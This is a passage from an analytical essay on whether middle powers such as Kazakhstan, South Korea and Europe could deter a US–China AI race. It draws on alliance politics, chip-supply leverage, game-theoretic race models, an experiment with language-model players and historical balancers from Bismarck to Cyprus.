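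Some signatories are still dealing with Beijing. Within days of signing, Australia agreed to talks with China on AI safety and governance. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, spoke of practical cooperation with China on AI in healthcare and manufacturing. The Standard regards this as evidence that Washington's bloc has limits, and it probably is. But both countries were hedging. Neither offered China anything that would help it win a race, or warned China or the United States about its conduct.

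### Kazakhstan's place in both

Kazakhstan went further and joined both groups. Its AI minister signed the Pax Silica declaration in Washington on 25 June 2026 and attended the founding of WAICO in Shanghai three weeks later. When RUSI's *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives* appeared in October, no other Pax Silica signatory belonged to WAICO. According to RUSI, Kazakhstan joined both because it needs technology from both superpowers and wants a say in the rules.

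Kazakhstan has cheap electricity and minerals that AI hardware requires. Fortune's *'Everyone is hedging'* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes a deal involving Nvidia to invest up to $10 billion in a "data center valley" there. Chinese direct investment in the country reached a record $2.8 billion in 2025. Dana Masalimova, a former Kazakh diplomat, told the reporters that her country did not want a "binary choice" but was in a "very precarious spot".

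Washington wants countries to choose sides. The State Department said that countries could not be "trusted partners" in Pax Silica while "substantively engaging" in initiatives that promote a competing vision of super intelligence. The unsent draft letter that Reuters uncovered in August was blunter. IntelliNews' *Washington may force Kazakhstan to choose between competing US, China AI alliances* quotes it as telling governments to "choose deliberately" because "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing". The word "substantively" in the public statement leaves some room, so Kazakhstan could perhaps keep a seat in WAICO if it did little there.

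The draft did not impress Central Asian governments. IntelliNews' *US effort to pressure Central Asian states on AI development falling flat* (2026) reports criticism in both Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan. Uzbekistan has joined WAICO and also wants more cooperation with the United States. Kyle Chan of Brookings told the Associated Press that Beijing has to court third countries to build a coalition, whereas Washington already has a strong network of allies. That competition gives countries between the two some power, mostly to get better terms for themselves.

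Kazakhstan could not decide the race. Even if Nvidia and its partners spent the whole $10 billion in one year, that would be less than 1.5 per cent of the capital spending that Brookings expects from five American companies in 2026. Other countries could provide much of the electricity, and Kazakhstan doesn't make the core technology. It has hedged successfully so far, but if it threatened to close its data centres to whichever power abandoned safety limits, both would probably look for sites elsewhere.

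The American demand for exclusivity could do more damage to a stronger state's position as a pivot. If South Korea had to give up its Chinese customers, it would have no trade with China left to withdraw and could threaten only Washington. This pressure is likely to grow if leaders expect advanced AI to decide wars. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* argues that a government with that expectation will guard its best systems closely and limit what third countries can learn about them.

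### Where leverage survives

The value of a middle power's position also depends on how AI develops. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, a Carnegie Endowment paper by Winter-Levy, Alasdair Phillips-Robins and Teddy Tawil (2026), sorts possible futures by the speed of progress at the frontier and by the "frontier premium", meaning how far the top systems outperform free or inexpensive substitutes. This gives four scenarios, named Chokepoint World, Tiered Access, Transform or Die, and Adopt for Advantage.

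In Chokepoint World, progress is fast and the premium is large. One company or a small group builds systems that others can't copy, because it protects its methods and has far more computing power. The United States keeps its lead in chips and restricts who may use its best models. Middle powers then depend on American goodwill unless they control something the United States would not want to lose. The Carnegie paper therefore advises some of them to take a role in the frontier supply chain that would make the United States reluctant to cut them off.

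The paper predicts that chokepoints will be valuable in almost all of these futures, and most valuable where AI poses the greatest danger to middle powers' economic and political standing. Its main evidence is the June 2026 directive to Anthropic and a similar restriction on OpenAI's GPT-5.6, both of which Washington later lifted. The paper does not claim that every middle power can get a chokepoint. It recommends keeping options open while the direction of progress is unclear.

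But keeping access to American models is an easier goal than stopping an American dash. An American president might let South Korea use a new model in return for memory chips, but refuse to halt a project that promised lasting dominance. In Chokepoint World, a cut-off is a stronger threat because there is more to lose, but the gain from ignoring it is also larger. If cheap systems were nearly as good as the best ones, middle powers could risk offending a supplier, but the winner of a dash would also gain less. Leverage that protects a country's own access may therefore not be enough for pivotal deterrence in any of the four.

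Leverage may not even protect a state's access if the other government ignores it. Leicht writes in *The Moonshot* that the suspension of Fable 5 was a side effect of an American dispute about domestic cybersecurity, and that officials did not seriously consider how it would affect allies. He still recommends building leverage and making deals, but he doubts that economic interdependence restrains such an administration. The same doubt applies to any pivotal state, because deterrence depends on somebody in Washington or Beijing weighing the threat before acting, and nobody seems to have done so before the June suspension.

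### Whether acting together would add enough

Brookings argues that middle powers together have enough assets to avoid subordination, even though none of them alone can match either superpower. Europe, Japan and South Korea supply the American chip industry with lithography systems, optics, materials, wafers and memory. Japan also has decades of data from robots and factories. South Korea produced eight notable AI models in 2025, by its science ministry's count, compared with 59 from the United States and 35 from China. Europe would also contribute money and a continental market.

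The proposal relies on customers more than on threats. Governments would commit part of their public purchasing to the group's systems and open their tenders to one another's companies. Suppliers could borrow against these orders before building anything, as Airbus did with orders from its launch customers. Members would get access to shared computers and models in proportion to their contributions, and a supermajority would approve the main allocations so that no single government could block them. Brookings contrasts Airbus with Gaia-X, a European cloud project that produced standards and pilot schemes but no competitor to the American companies.

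Brookings estimates that its proposal would cost several hundred billion dollars over several years, while the most plausible European and national programmes could provide only tens of billions. Noetra, the Japanese project it proposes to build on, plans to run on about 27,500 Nvidia chips, so it would remain exposed to American decisions.

Gideon Rachman is more sceptical in a Financial Times column, which The Straits Times republished as *The trouble with the middle powers project* (2026) and Búsqueda republished in Spanish as *Las limitaciones del plan de las potencias medias*. He welcomes some of what middle powers have achieved together, including European funding for Ukraine after the United States withdrew its own, but he sees little chance that they will catch up in AI. Mistral, often called Europe's leading AI company, was recently worth about $24 billion, while Anthropic was worth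 $1.5 trillion when it went public in November. In energy, Europe can reduce its reliance on American oil and gas by switching to renewables, but it would then rely on China for solar panels, batteries and rare earths.

His third objection concerns diplomacy. Japan and South Korea have long had tense relations, India would resent being called a middle power, and the presidents of Brazil and Argentina are political opposites. Even the Europeans proposed a negotiating team for Ukraine of five governments and two EU institutions. When the leaders of the United States, China and Russia met in Shenzhen in November, nobody represented the rest.

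The figures support Rachman on money and models, and Brookings largely concedes the point. His case is weaker on supplies. The technology he discusses is digital services and AI models, where middle powers are weakest, and he does not weigh the machines and memory chips that American companies buy from them. If those suppliers stopped deliveries together, Anthropic's market value would not enable it to make lithography machines.

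The diplomatic objection is the most damaging for a pivot. To make a collective threat, governments must agree on what the rivals did and take a common position while the dash is still under way. Brookings doesn't require such agreement, because it wants middle powers to preserve their own choices and advises them not to use their supplies as pressure. Such limited cooperation could usefully make its members harder to bully, but it would give neither Washington nor Beijing much reason to slow down.

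The two powers may also prefer to deal with each other directly. VOA reports that in September American and Chinese officials discussed an emergency channel for notifying each other of serious AI incidents, although it is not yet working. If they can settle such matters between themselves, a third party will have less influence but will also be less needed.

### Slow leverage and a fast frontier

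A middle power that overcame all these obstacles and made a credible threat would still have to carry it out in time. In the earlier worked example, rival A's dash had a 0.60 chance of success if the pivot stayed out and a 0.30 chance if the pivot opposed it, and A dashed only if its chance was above 0.50. That example assumed that opposition took effect at once. Suppose instead that a chip cut-off takes six months to hurt A, and that the damage is proportional to the share of the dash that then remains.

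If A's dash lasts 18 months, the cut-off hurts A for two thirds of that time, and A's chance falls to 0.40. If the dash lasts nine months, the cut-off hurts for only one third, and A's chance falls to 0.50, the highest chance at which A is still deterred. A would go ahead with a shorter dash even if it were certain of opposition. If the pivot also needed three months to confirm what was happening and pass a law, the cut-off would come too late to deter any dash shorter than 13.5 months.

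American retaliation could take effect long before a pivot's ban on chip exports caused a shortage in America. Anthropic extended access to Mythos to governments and institutions in 15 partner countries, and less than two weeks later Washington ordered it to cut off foreigners. A government that relied on such a model for cyber defence could lose it overnight, so a pivot would need to prepare for a cut-off before threatening to ban chip exports. Brookings recommends stocks of advanced chips, software that can move between cloud providers, and open-weight models as a fallback.

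These preparations take years. The EU opened its tender for large AI data centres in July 2026 and expects the first to operate in about mid-2028. American developers produced 59 notable models in 2025, and at that rate they would release over a hundred more before then. The number of models is only a crude measure of progress, but Europe would be planning its independence around systems that several newer generations may have overtaken. Noetra aims for a model that handles several kinds of data around fiscal year 2028 and one designed for robots around fiscal year 2030. The joint frontier model whose cost Leicht estimated in his interview with Reed would take four years.

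Changing partners also gets harder the longer a country waits. Brookings warns that as foreign AI moves from offices into factories and public services, data builds up in proprietary systems and workers learn skills that suit only one platform. A government might keep its legal right to switch between American and Chinese suppliers but find that switching would shut down its hospitals for weeks. The rivals would know this and take its threat to switch less seriously.

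Suppliers of chips and chipmaking machines have a little more time, because their customers can't replace them quickly. The Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea could still affect the result if AI progress levels off or if a decisive lead takes several years to build. If a dash for that lead takes less than a year, control of running data centres is the only leverage in the table that would reliably work in time, and most of the largest data centres are in the United States and China.

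## What game-theoretic models imply about a third party

A middle power that could act in time would still face rivals who plan around it. Each rival would consider what the pivot is likely to do, what the other rival expects, and whether a better offer could change the pivot's mind. Game theorists have studied such calculations in two literatures that rarely overlap. Models of coalitions include three or more states that can change sides but leave out AI. Most models of AI races have only two players, though they include speed, safety and disaster. Any conclusion drawn from either literature about a pivot in an AI race is therefore partly inference.

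### Three powers that can change sides

In 1956 the sociologist Theodore Caplow proposed a theory of coalitions in groups of three. He assumed that each member wants to control as many of the others as it can, that a stronger member controls a weaker one, and that two members who combine add their strengths. Suppose A has strength 8, B has 6 and C has 4, so any two can dominate the third. B has little reason to join A, which would control it, but if B joins C, it controls C and shares control of A. The theory therefore predicts that C, the weakest member, will join either A or B and end up on the winning side.

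*On Coalition Formation in Simple Games* (Shenoy, 1978) restates Caplow's theory mathematically, along with a competing one by William Gamson. Gamson assumed that members expect to share the winnings in proportion to the strength they bring. C would then get 40 per cent with B but only 33 per cent with A, and B would get 60 per cent with C but only 43 per cent with A. B and C prefer each other, so they unite against A, the strongest member. Given the same distribution of power, C balances in Gamson's theory but could join either A or B in Caplow's. To predict a pivot's choice, a rival therefore has to know what the pivot wants as well as how strong it is.

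States can also give up resources to survive. Niou and Ordeshook (1986), in *A Theory of the Balance of Power in International Systems*, assumed that leaders want more resources but also want their countries to survive. They distinguished stability in which no nation's existence is threatened from stability in which no nation's resources are threatened.

The same three states illustrate the difference. Suppose any group with more than half of the 18 units of strength can destroy the rest, and B and C plan to destroy A. A can give 3 units to B, which then has 9, exactly half. If B took any share of what A has left, B would have more than half and could destroy C next. C therefore has a reason to protect A. All three survive, but A has given up more than a third of its strength.

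R. Harrison Wagner reached similarly hopeful conclusions in 1986 with a different model. He found that systems of two to five states can be stable, that conflicts of interest help keep them stable, and that three is the most stable number in a well-defined sense. Each type of system he considered had at least one distribution of power that led to both peace and stability.

Shifting coalitions help in these models because a threatened state can always outbid its attackers. But according to Van Belle (1998), in *Balance of Power and System Stability*, stability in this literature means only "the continued survival of all participants", and participants can survive after fighting wars or giving up much of what they own. Two AI powers could both survive their rivalry in this sense and still lose control of the systems they built. Ordeshook, Niou and Rose (1989), in *The Balance of Power Stability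 in International Systems*, added economic growth, preventive war, the costs of war and geography to the models. They found a fundamental conflict between "balancers" and "central powers", so location may limit who can act as a balancer.

A distribution of power that allows stability also does not guarantee it. In Li and Morse (2018), *The Power Allocation Game on A Network*, each country divides its power between supporting its friends and opposing its enemies. When all the countries are enemies, an exact balance is possible if and only if none is stronger than the others combined. Countries A, B and C, with strengths of 8, 6 and 4, meet this condition. If A and B direct 5 units at each other, A and C direct 3, and B and C direct 1, all their power is used up and none can win. But the same strengths allow three other equilibria, each with a different country as the only survivor. Even C,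 the weakest, can survive alone if A and B exhaust themselves fighting each other.

Li and Morse give a historical example of a third party with that motive. In 1791 Catherine the Great told her secretary that she wanted to involve Austria and Prussia in French affairs so that she would have her hands free. A chip-producing state might similarly profit from a long contest between the United States and China, as long as both kept buying. Countries in this model cannot change friends or enemies, so it does not directly apply to a pivot that switches sides.

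Other models are less favourable to switching sides. In 1999 Robert Powell modelled a third state's choice and found no general tendency to balance. In 2015 Matthew Jackson and Stephen Nei studied whole networks of alliances, in which countries add allies they need and drop those they don't. They found that without international trade, no network is both peaceful and stable. Trade gives countries a reason to keep allies even when they face no immediate threat, and it makes attacking a partner more costly. In this model, shifting coalitions make the network unstable, so a pivot would do more good by trading steadily with both rivals than by moving between them.

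### Two firms and a moving safety threshold

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published the first formal model of an AI race in 2016. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and each can go faster by taking fewer precautions. The winner's precautions determine the chance of disaster. The model implies that additional teams can increase the danger, and that knowing more about one another's capabilities increases it too. When every team knows the others' capabilities, the leader can take only as many precautions as its lead over the runner-up allows. Additional teams narrow this lead on average. If each team's capability is a random number between 0 and 1, the average lead is one third with two teams and one sixth with five. By this logic, middle powers that built their own frontier model would make the race more dangerous.

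In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) reach the opposite conclusion about information. Writing after Amodei's September 2026 call for developers to slow down so that safety research and institutions could catch up, they ask when profit-seeking firms would do so without government intervention. Their model has two firms and no third party. Each firm chooses its speed at every moment, from a complete pause to full speed. A safety threshold, which represents the progress of safety research and institutions, advances at a fixed speed slower than the firms' full speed. Once the more capable firm passes the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

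Five quantities determine what the firms do:

- *r* is the rate at which they discount future profits.
- *g* is the speed of safety progress, as a share of the firms' maximum speed.
- *α* measures how fast a firm's profit grows with its own capability.
- *β* measures how fast its profit falls as its rival's capability grows.
- *λ* is the hazard, the rate at which disaster arrives while the leader is past the threshold.

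The simplest case has a constant hazard and two firms that start level at the threshold. If both keep pace with safety, their profits grow at the rate *g*(*α* − *β*) without any risk. Each unit of current profit then represents a total value of 1/(*r* − *g*(*α* − *β*)). If both race, their profits grow faster, at *α* − *β*, but the hazard reduces the value of the future just as discounting does, and the total is 1/(*r* − (*α* − *β*) + *λ*). Racing is worth more when

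*λ* < (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*).

Below this cutoff, racing is stable and permanent pacing is not, because either firm could gain by racing whatever the other did.

A higher cutoff, (1 − *g*)*α*, applies to a leader at the threshold whose rival will race regardless. It equals the profit growth the leader gives up by slowing down to the speed of safety progress. In return, the leader avoids the hazard until its rival catches up. When the hazard is above this cutoff, slowing down is worthwhile even if the rival races, so only pacing is stable. Between the two cutoffs, both racing and pacing are stable, and each firm does what it expects the other to do.

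Fudenberg and Koh illustrate the middle region with *α* = 2, *β* = 1, *r* = 3 and *g* = 0.5, which puts the cutoffs at 0.5 and 1.0. The hazard in their example rises with distance from the threshold but is equivalent to a constant 0.9. A leader with a small advantage can race immediately or slow down until its rival catches up. If the rival would then go on racing, slowing down is worth 0.3396 per unit of initial profit and racing immediately is worth 0.3448, so the leader races, although the difference is only 1.5 per cent. If the leader expected the rival to keep pace with safety after catching up, it would slow down.

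When safety starts far behind, waiting for it to catch up means giving up so much growth and bearing so much risk in the meantime that the leader prefers to race permanently. A third party that hopes to encourage pacing should therefore act before the gap becomes large.

In an extension of the model, firms see a rival's new capabilities only when it deploys them. A firm can then race in secret and build a lead that its rival discovers too late. With the same numbers and a constant hazard of 0.9, pacing is stable only if the delay before a rival sees new capabilities is shorter than about 0.61 units of time. One unit of time is how long a firm at full speed takes to gain one unit of capability. Above the higher cutoff, pacing can survive any delay. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that placing outside evaluators inside the firms, such as staff from the testing organisation METR, could shorten the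 delay.

This result differs from Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's because teams in their model choose their precautions only once. A team that learns about its rivals can cut its own precautions but cannot respond to later moves. When firms can change speed at any time, information lets each respond when the other accelerates, and the prospect of that response discourages secret racing. Real developers can change speed, so the newer model is probably the better guide to what a pivot should reveal.

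### What a pivot could change

The effects of adding a pivot to this model have to be inferred. A pivot might reduce what firms gain from greater capability (*α*), speed up safety work (*g*), or shorten the delay before rivals see each other's progress. It might also reduce the harm that one firm's progress does to the other (*β*), for example by buying from the laggard. The table shows how three of these changes would move the cutoffs when the hazard is a constant 0.9.

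| Change | Lower cutoff | Higher cutoff | What is stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 1.00 | Racing or pacing |
| *α* falls from 2 to 1.7 | 0.35 | 0.85 | Pacing only |
| *g* rises from 0.5 to 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.80 | Pacing only |
| *β* falls from 1 to 0.1 | 0.95 | 1.00 | Racing only |

Modest changes in the reward for capability or in the speed of safety work are enough to make racing unstable here. A government could fund safety research without taking either side, so this is the least provocative way for a pivotal actor to help. But Fudenberg and Koh show that if the hazard grows in proportion to the distance from the threshold, racing can remain stable even when safety advances almost as fast as the firms do.

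Protecting the laggard makes racing more attractive to both firms, contrary to what a balancer might hope. When firms do each other little harm, both can profit from advancing together. A pivot that only softened the consequences of falling behind could therefore weaken their mutual interest in restraint.

A pivot could also close its market to any firm past the safety threshold. Suppose it accounts for a share *m* of each firm's profits, can see who is past the threshold, and acts at once. Racing is then worth only 1 − *m* times as much. Extending the model in this way, a leader does better to slow down, even against a rival that always races, if

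*m* > ((1 − *g*)*α* − *λ*)/(*r* + *β* − *gα*).

With the numbers above, the right-hand side is (1 − *λ*)/3. The pivot would need to account for about 3 per cent of the firms' profits if the hazard were 0.9, a quarter if it were 0.25, and a third if the firms saw no danger. A large market might account for that much, but the required share would be higher if the market closed slowly or the firms could sell elsewhere.

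If the pivot treats both firms alike, the threat of losing its market gives each firm a reason to slow down whatever the other does. Fear of disaster is less effective in this respect, because a disaster would harm both firms, and a firm that is level with a racing rival cannot avoid the danger by slowing down alone.

### Punishing or reassuring

The most useful kind of pivot depends on why the rivals race. In a prisoner's dilemma, each rival does best by racing while the other holds back, so both race even though both would be better off if neither did. In a trust dilemma, each prefers mutual restraint to any other outcome and races only because it fears that the other will. Katzke and Futerman argue that superintelligence presents a trust dilemma because the dangers of a race are so great that a state that puts survival first should not want to risk them even to win.

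These invented payoffs show the difference.

| | Both hold back | Race alone | Hold back alone | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Trust dilemma | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

In the trust dilemma, a rival that thinks the other will hold back with probability *q* expects 5*q* from holding back and 1 + 2*q* from racing, so it holds back if *q* is above one third. A third party can therefore encourage restraint without threatening anyone, by carrying credible information between the rivals, hosting inspectors, or doing anything else that makes each more confident that the other will hold back.

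In the prisoner's dilemma, a rival's confidence that the other will hold back does not help, because racing gives it a higher payoff whatever the other does. The rivals may still restrain each other through repeated dealings if they are patient enough. Otherwise a pivot has to change the payoffs. Suppose it cuts the payoff for racing alone from 5 to 2.5. Mutual restraint is then worth more than racing alone, but a rival that expects the other to race will still race. It will hold back only if it thinks the chance that the other will hold back is above two thirds.

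A pivot that only punishes a dash turns a prisoner's dilemma into a trust dilemma, so it still has to reassure the rivals. It could do so by also helping a rival that holds back while the other dashes. If that rival gets 1 instead of 0, it does better to hold back whenever there is any chance that the other will too. The help could be money or defensive technology rather than chips, which might bring that rival into the race.

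Ambiguity looks worse in the trust dilemma than in Crawford's theory. When a pivot keeps both rivals unsure, neither can rule out that it would side with the other after the other dashes. If this possibility lowers the value of holding back alone from 0 to −2, each rival will hold back only if it puts the chance of the other's restraint above 60 per cent, instead of 33 per cent. A pivot that is vague about whom it would help could therefore start the race it intends to prevent.

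Fudenberg and Koh's model suggests when each dilemma is likely to arise. In the middle region, both firms would rather pace together but each needs to trust the other to do so, so their position resembles a trust dilemma. If capabilities stay hidden for too long, the firms still prefer joint pacing but cannot sustain it, as in a prisoner's dilemma. When the hazard is low, they face neither dilemma, because they earn more by racing together and the public bears the risk. A pivot would then have nothing to reassure them about, and only a change in their profits would slow them down.

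Katzke and Futerman's conclusion depends on governments being rational and well informed about the danger. They also expect a superintelligence project to be easy to distinguish from civilian AI and separate from the wider economy, which would make an agreement easier to verify. That expectation is questionable because the leading developers sell general-purpose systems to ordinary customers and use the same data centres and researchers to produce the next generation.

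### When a pause suits both states

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model two states that can each race towards superintelligence or pause. Whether a race is inevitable depends on how far ahead one state is, how much the winner gains over the loser, how certain both are about what it takes to succeed, and how costly a loss of control would be. They assume that pausing is completely safe and that racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers.

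The model's four possible situations are Safe Harmony, Trust, Preemption and Subversion. The last column below is inference, since this model has no third party either.

| Situation | What the states do | What a pivot could usefully do |
|---|---|---|
| Safe Harmony | Both pause | Very little |
| Trust | Both pause or both race, depending on what they expect | Reassure each about the other |
| Preemption | Both race | Reduce the gains from winning, or punish both |
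| Subversion | The leader pauses and the laggard races | Restrain the laggard |

The results in the table count against a pivot always supporting the weaker side. In Subversion, only the weaker state is racing, and the pivot's help would bring it closer to winning recklessly. Preemption is most common when the states are nearly level, because a small cut in safety can then decide who wins. This supports the earlier objection that a balancer makes a race more dangerous by keeping it close.

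A pivot could do more good by reducing the winner's advantage, *W*. In the model, a state values a safe victory at 1 and a safe defeat at 1 − *W*. Suppose two evenly matched states both pause, and each has an even chance of winning safely later. Each then expects 1 − *W*/2. If one races while the other pauses, suppose it has a 90 per cent chance of winning, and a 15 per cent chance that its victory ends in a catastrophe valued at −*C*. This is a simplified calculation with an invented chance of winning, not the paper's formula. If the winner takes everything (*W* = 1), pausing is better only when *C* exceeds about 2, or twice the value of winning. If *W* falls to 0.7, *C* has to exceed only about 1.1.

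Middle powers might reduce the winner's advantage by helping the loser defend itself, or by promising to trade with it afterwards. Roussel and colleagues model a contest for a prize, in which making defeat less harmful makes winning less urgent. The earlier result, that protecting the laggard encourages both firms to race, comes from Fudenberg and Koh's different model, in which firms earn money throughout and less damaging competition lets both earn more as they advance. Protecting the loser is therefore more promising between governments that fear domination than between companies seeking sales.

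Roussel and colleagues also find that uncertainty about what superintelligence requires makes a pause more attractive, because neither state can be confident of winning. A pivot that publicised one rival's breakthroughs could reduce this uncertainty and encourage both to race. It would do better to share evidence of accidents and failed safety tests, which would make losing control seem more harmful. The paper argues that this perception is already growing, and cites a poll in which 64 per cent of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable.

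The result is less surprising than the paper's title suggests, because a rational state will pause if a catastrophe would be bad enough and pausing removes the risk. The dispute is about whether leaders believe both conditions hold. Two of the contributors work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence, though this does not affect the mathematics. The states also choose only once, so neither can respond when the other breaks a pause, and this omission matters more for a pivotal actor.

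### An experiment with three to five companies

Few experiments have tested races with more than two players. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) used language models instead of people to play the companies. In each round, every company chose Safe, which advanced it by 1, or Unsafe, which advanced it by 1.5 and gave a higher immediate payoff. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each round. The company furthest ahead won a prize of 100, but it could lose everything in a setback. The chance of a setback rose with the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent.

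Two small OpenAI models, GPT-5-nano and GPT-5.4-nano, played against copies of themselves in groups of three, four and five companies. They completed 180 races and made 6,120 decisions. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16.2 per cent of the time with three companies, 26.8 per cent with four and 21.9 per cent with five. The figures for GPT-5.4-nano were 83.7, 87.0 and 84.0 per cent. Neither model chose Unsafe steadily more often as the group grew, although a simple reading of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman would suggest that pattern.

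Pham and colleagues do not claim to have measured the effect of group size, because adding companies also changed the payoffs and lengthened the instructions. They ran only ten races for each combination of model, group size and risk level. The players may also have understood the game poorly, since in a separate test another model recalled the rules correctly 97.4 per cent of the time but worked out the next state of the race correctly only 22.2 per cent of the time. Telling models to be risk-seeking instead of cautious raised their share of Unsafe choices by 50.5 to 98.3 percentage points, far more than any difference between groups of three and five.

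The comparison with people, which uses data from an earlier two-player experiment by Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han with 341 participants, is more informative. The opponent's previous choice best predicted what a participant did next, and participants who had fallen behind were more likely to choose Unsafe. If governments behave similarly, a pivot that persuades one rival to show restraint may also influence the other, and a cut-off that leaves one rival far behind may make it more reckless. The evidence for either effect is weak, because the participants played for small stakes against a single opponent and the study measured an association.

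Under the rules of the game, pivotal deterrence could also fail if the pivot notices only large violations. Against an opponent that plays Safe for nine rounds, a company can win the whole prize with a single Unsafe round, which carries a risk of less than 7 per cent even when the maximum risk of a setback is 60 per cent. No player in the experiment could stay out of the race and shift its support between the companies, so the study could not test a pivot directly.

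### A paid matchmaker

A third party could also charge the rivals for a useful service. Kapelko (2026), in *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*, proposes an organisation that would arrange deals between AI laboratories to share computing power, data and research. It would charge a fee for each deal and spend the money on alignment research. A Pigouvian fee is set equal to the harm that a transaction causes other people, in this case the added danger from faster progress.

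The proposal builds on a model by Tan in which laboratories sometimes race even though the expected losses outweigh the gains, because each fears being second. If the winner takes everything, any expected damage at all can create this situation. If the runner-up keeps a share *S* of the value, the damage *D* has to exceed

*IS*/((1 − 2*S*)(1 − *π*)),

where *I* is the cost of the investment and *π* is the chance that the AI is safe. With *I* = 1 and *π* = 0.9, the damage must exceed about 3.3 if the runner-up gets 20 per cent, and 7.5 if it gets 30 per cent. This agrees with the moratorium model that softening defeat can make a race for a prize less likely.

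Kapelko assumes that laboratories would gain from cooperating but find deals too expensive to arrange alone. They would voluntarily use a third-party matchmaker if its fee were lower than both the gain from the deal and the cost of arranging it themselves. The matchmaker would ban any laboratory that used its introductions and then avoided the fee. Suppose each laboratory expects one deal per period and gains 5 from it, before paying half of a fee of 2. Avoiding the fee saves the laboratory 1 now but loses it 4 in every later period. Paying is better if the laboratory gives the next period more than 20 per cent of the weight it gives the present one. The threat of a ban would fail only near the end of a race, when laboratories expect few more deals.

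The fee is a bigger problem than Kapelko acknowledges. A disaster that harms the whole world could easily do more damage than the laboratories are worth, so a fee that covered the added risk might exceed any gain from cooperating. With a safety-learning rate of 0.1 a year, five years of research before deployment, and laboratories whose value grows by 20 per cent a year, the fee in Kapelko's formula exceeds the gain once the damage is more than about 1.65 times the two laboratories' combined value. The laboratories would then refuse the deal, which would be the right outcome for a dangerous deal but would leave the matchmaker with no money for research.

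The research could also speed up the race, since methods for understanding or controlling AI often make it more capable. Kapelko shows that if too much of the funded work has this effect, arranging more deals cannot make the mechanism succeed. In a stricter version of the model, even a small leakage into capabilities eventually outweighs the benefits as the number of deals grows. The matchmaker would therefore have to select projects that improve safety without adding much to general capabilities, and for much alignment research there is no agreed way to measure this.

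A middle power with spare computing capacity could try to become such a matchmaker. It would gain influence over both rivals by controlling access to something they want, and it could exclude either without helping the other. But Kapelko's matchmaker publishes its spending and admission decisions so that members can tell if it abandons its stated purpose. A state in this role would have to be far more open about its intentions than Crawford's pivot is.

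## What historical balancers achieved

Governments acted as pivots between rivals long before game theorists modelled the role. Seven cases from the 1870s to the 1970s can be compared on five points: whether the pivot could change the outcome, whether the rivals had other allies, whether the pivot could see who moved first, whether its position was clear or ambiguous, and what happened to agreements afterwards.

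### Bismarck between Austria-Hungary and Russia

In 1875 a revolt against Ottoman rule began in Herzegovina and spread through the Balkans. Russia saw a chance to weaken the Ottoman Empire, while Austria-Hungary feared a large Slav state on its southern border. Otto von Bismarck, the German chancellor, had brought both powers into the League of the Three Emperors in 1873. If the two fought, the one he didn't support might turn to France, which Germany had defeated in 1871.

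In the autumn of 1876 Tsar Alexander II asked whether Germany would stay neutral in a war between Russia and Austria-Hungary. Bismarck replied that Germany could tolerate battles between its two friends, but not a defeat that ended either one's position as a great power. He didn't promise to help Vienna against Russia either. A few months later Austria-Hungary agreed with Russia to stay neutral while Russia fought the Ottomans, in return for Bosnia and Herzegovina.

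Most of Crawford's conditions for pivotal deterrence were present. Germany had the strongest army in Europe, and Bismarck could see when others mobilised theirs. France was still too weak to help Russia much, although Austria-Hungary might have found a partner in Britain. Bismarck made clear which result he would not accept but stayed vague about how he would prevent it.

Still, Austria-Hungary may have had its own reasons to keep the peace. Diószegi (1997), in *Bismarck; Andrássy és a balkáni válság 1875–1877-ben*, attributes its neutrality partly to hopes of gaining territory and partly to the lack of an alternative. The lack of an alternative is compatible with Crawford's theory, because Vienna might have had one if Bismarck had promised it support, but the hope of territory is a rival explanation. Diószegi adds that Bismarck considered a war against Turkey the lesser evil, so the peace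 between his two friends left Turkey worse off.

The Congress of Berlin in 1878, with Bismarck presiding, also left Russia resentful, because it had to give up part of what it had won by defeating the Ottomans. The Three Emperors' League collapsed, and in 1879 Bismarck signed a defensive alliance with Austria-Hungary. Zagare and Kilgour (2006), in *The Deterrence-Versus-Restraint Dilemma in Extended Deterrence*, explain that he wanted to discourage a Russian challenge and encourage Vienna to settle its Balkan dispute with Russia. They judge the policy a success, because by 1881 Germany, Austria-Hungary and Russia were in a new league.

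Advocates of commitment can also cite this success, since the new league followed Germany's promise to defend Austria-Hungary against Russia. But Germany had not promised to join a war that Austria-Hungary started, so its support still depended on which side attacked first. A chip-producing state could do the same by allying with Washington while making clear that the alliance did not cover an American dash ahead in AI.

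Bismarck could have added Britain to his alliance instead of returning to Russia. Erich Eyck's *Bismarck and the German Empire* gives several reasons why he did not. Bismarck wanted only alliances he could lead, and Britain was too strong to follow him. He also distrusted a foreign policy that depended on public opinion and elections. In 1880 British voters replaced Lord Beaconsfield with William Gladstone, whom Bismarck disliked. Rivals today might similarly doubt any democratic pivot whose next government could reverse its position.

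The new league lapsed in 1887 after another Balkan crisis. Bismarck replaced it with the secret Reinsurance Treaty with Russia, which his successors let expire in 1890. Russia then allied with France, which gave it the other useful ally that Crawford warns about, and Germany no longer held its position between the two eastern empires.

### The United States between Greece and Turkey

In the 1960s the United States tried to keep two of its allies, Greece and Turkey, from fighting over Cyprus. The island had become independent in 1960 under treaties that allowed Britain, Greece and Turkey to act if the constitutional settlement broke down. Fighting between Greek and Turkish Cypriots began in December 1963, and by June 1964 Turkey was preparing to land troops. Miller and Patterson, in *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1964–1968, Volume XVI, Cyprus; Greece; Turkey*, describe the American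 aim as keeping NATO together by preventing violence on the island that would provoke a clash between Greece and Turkey.

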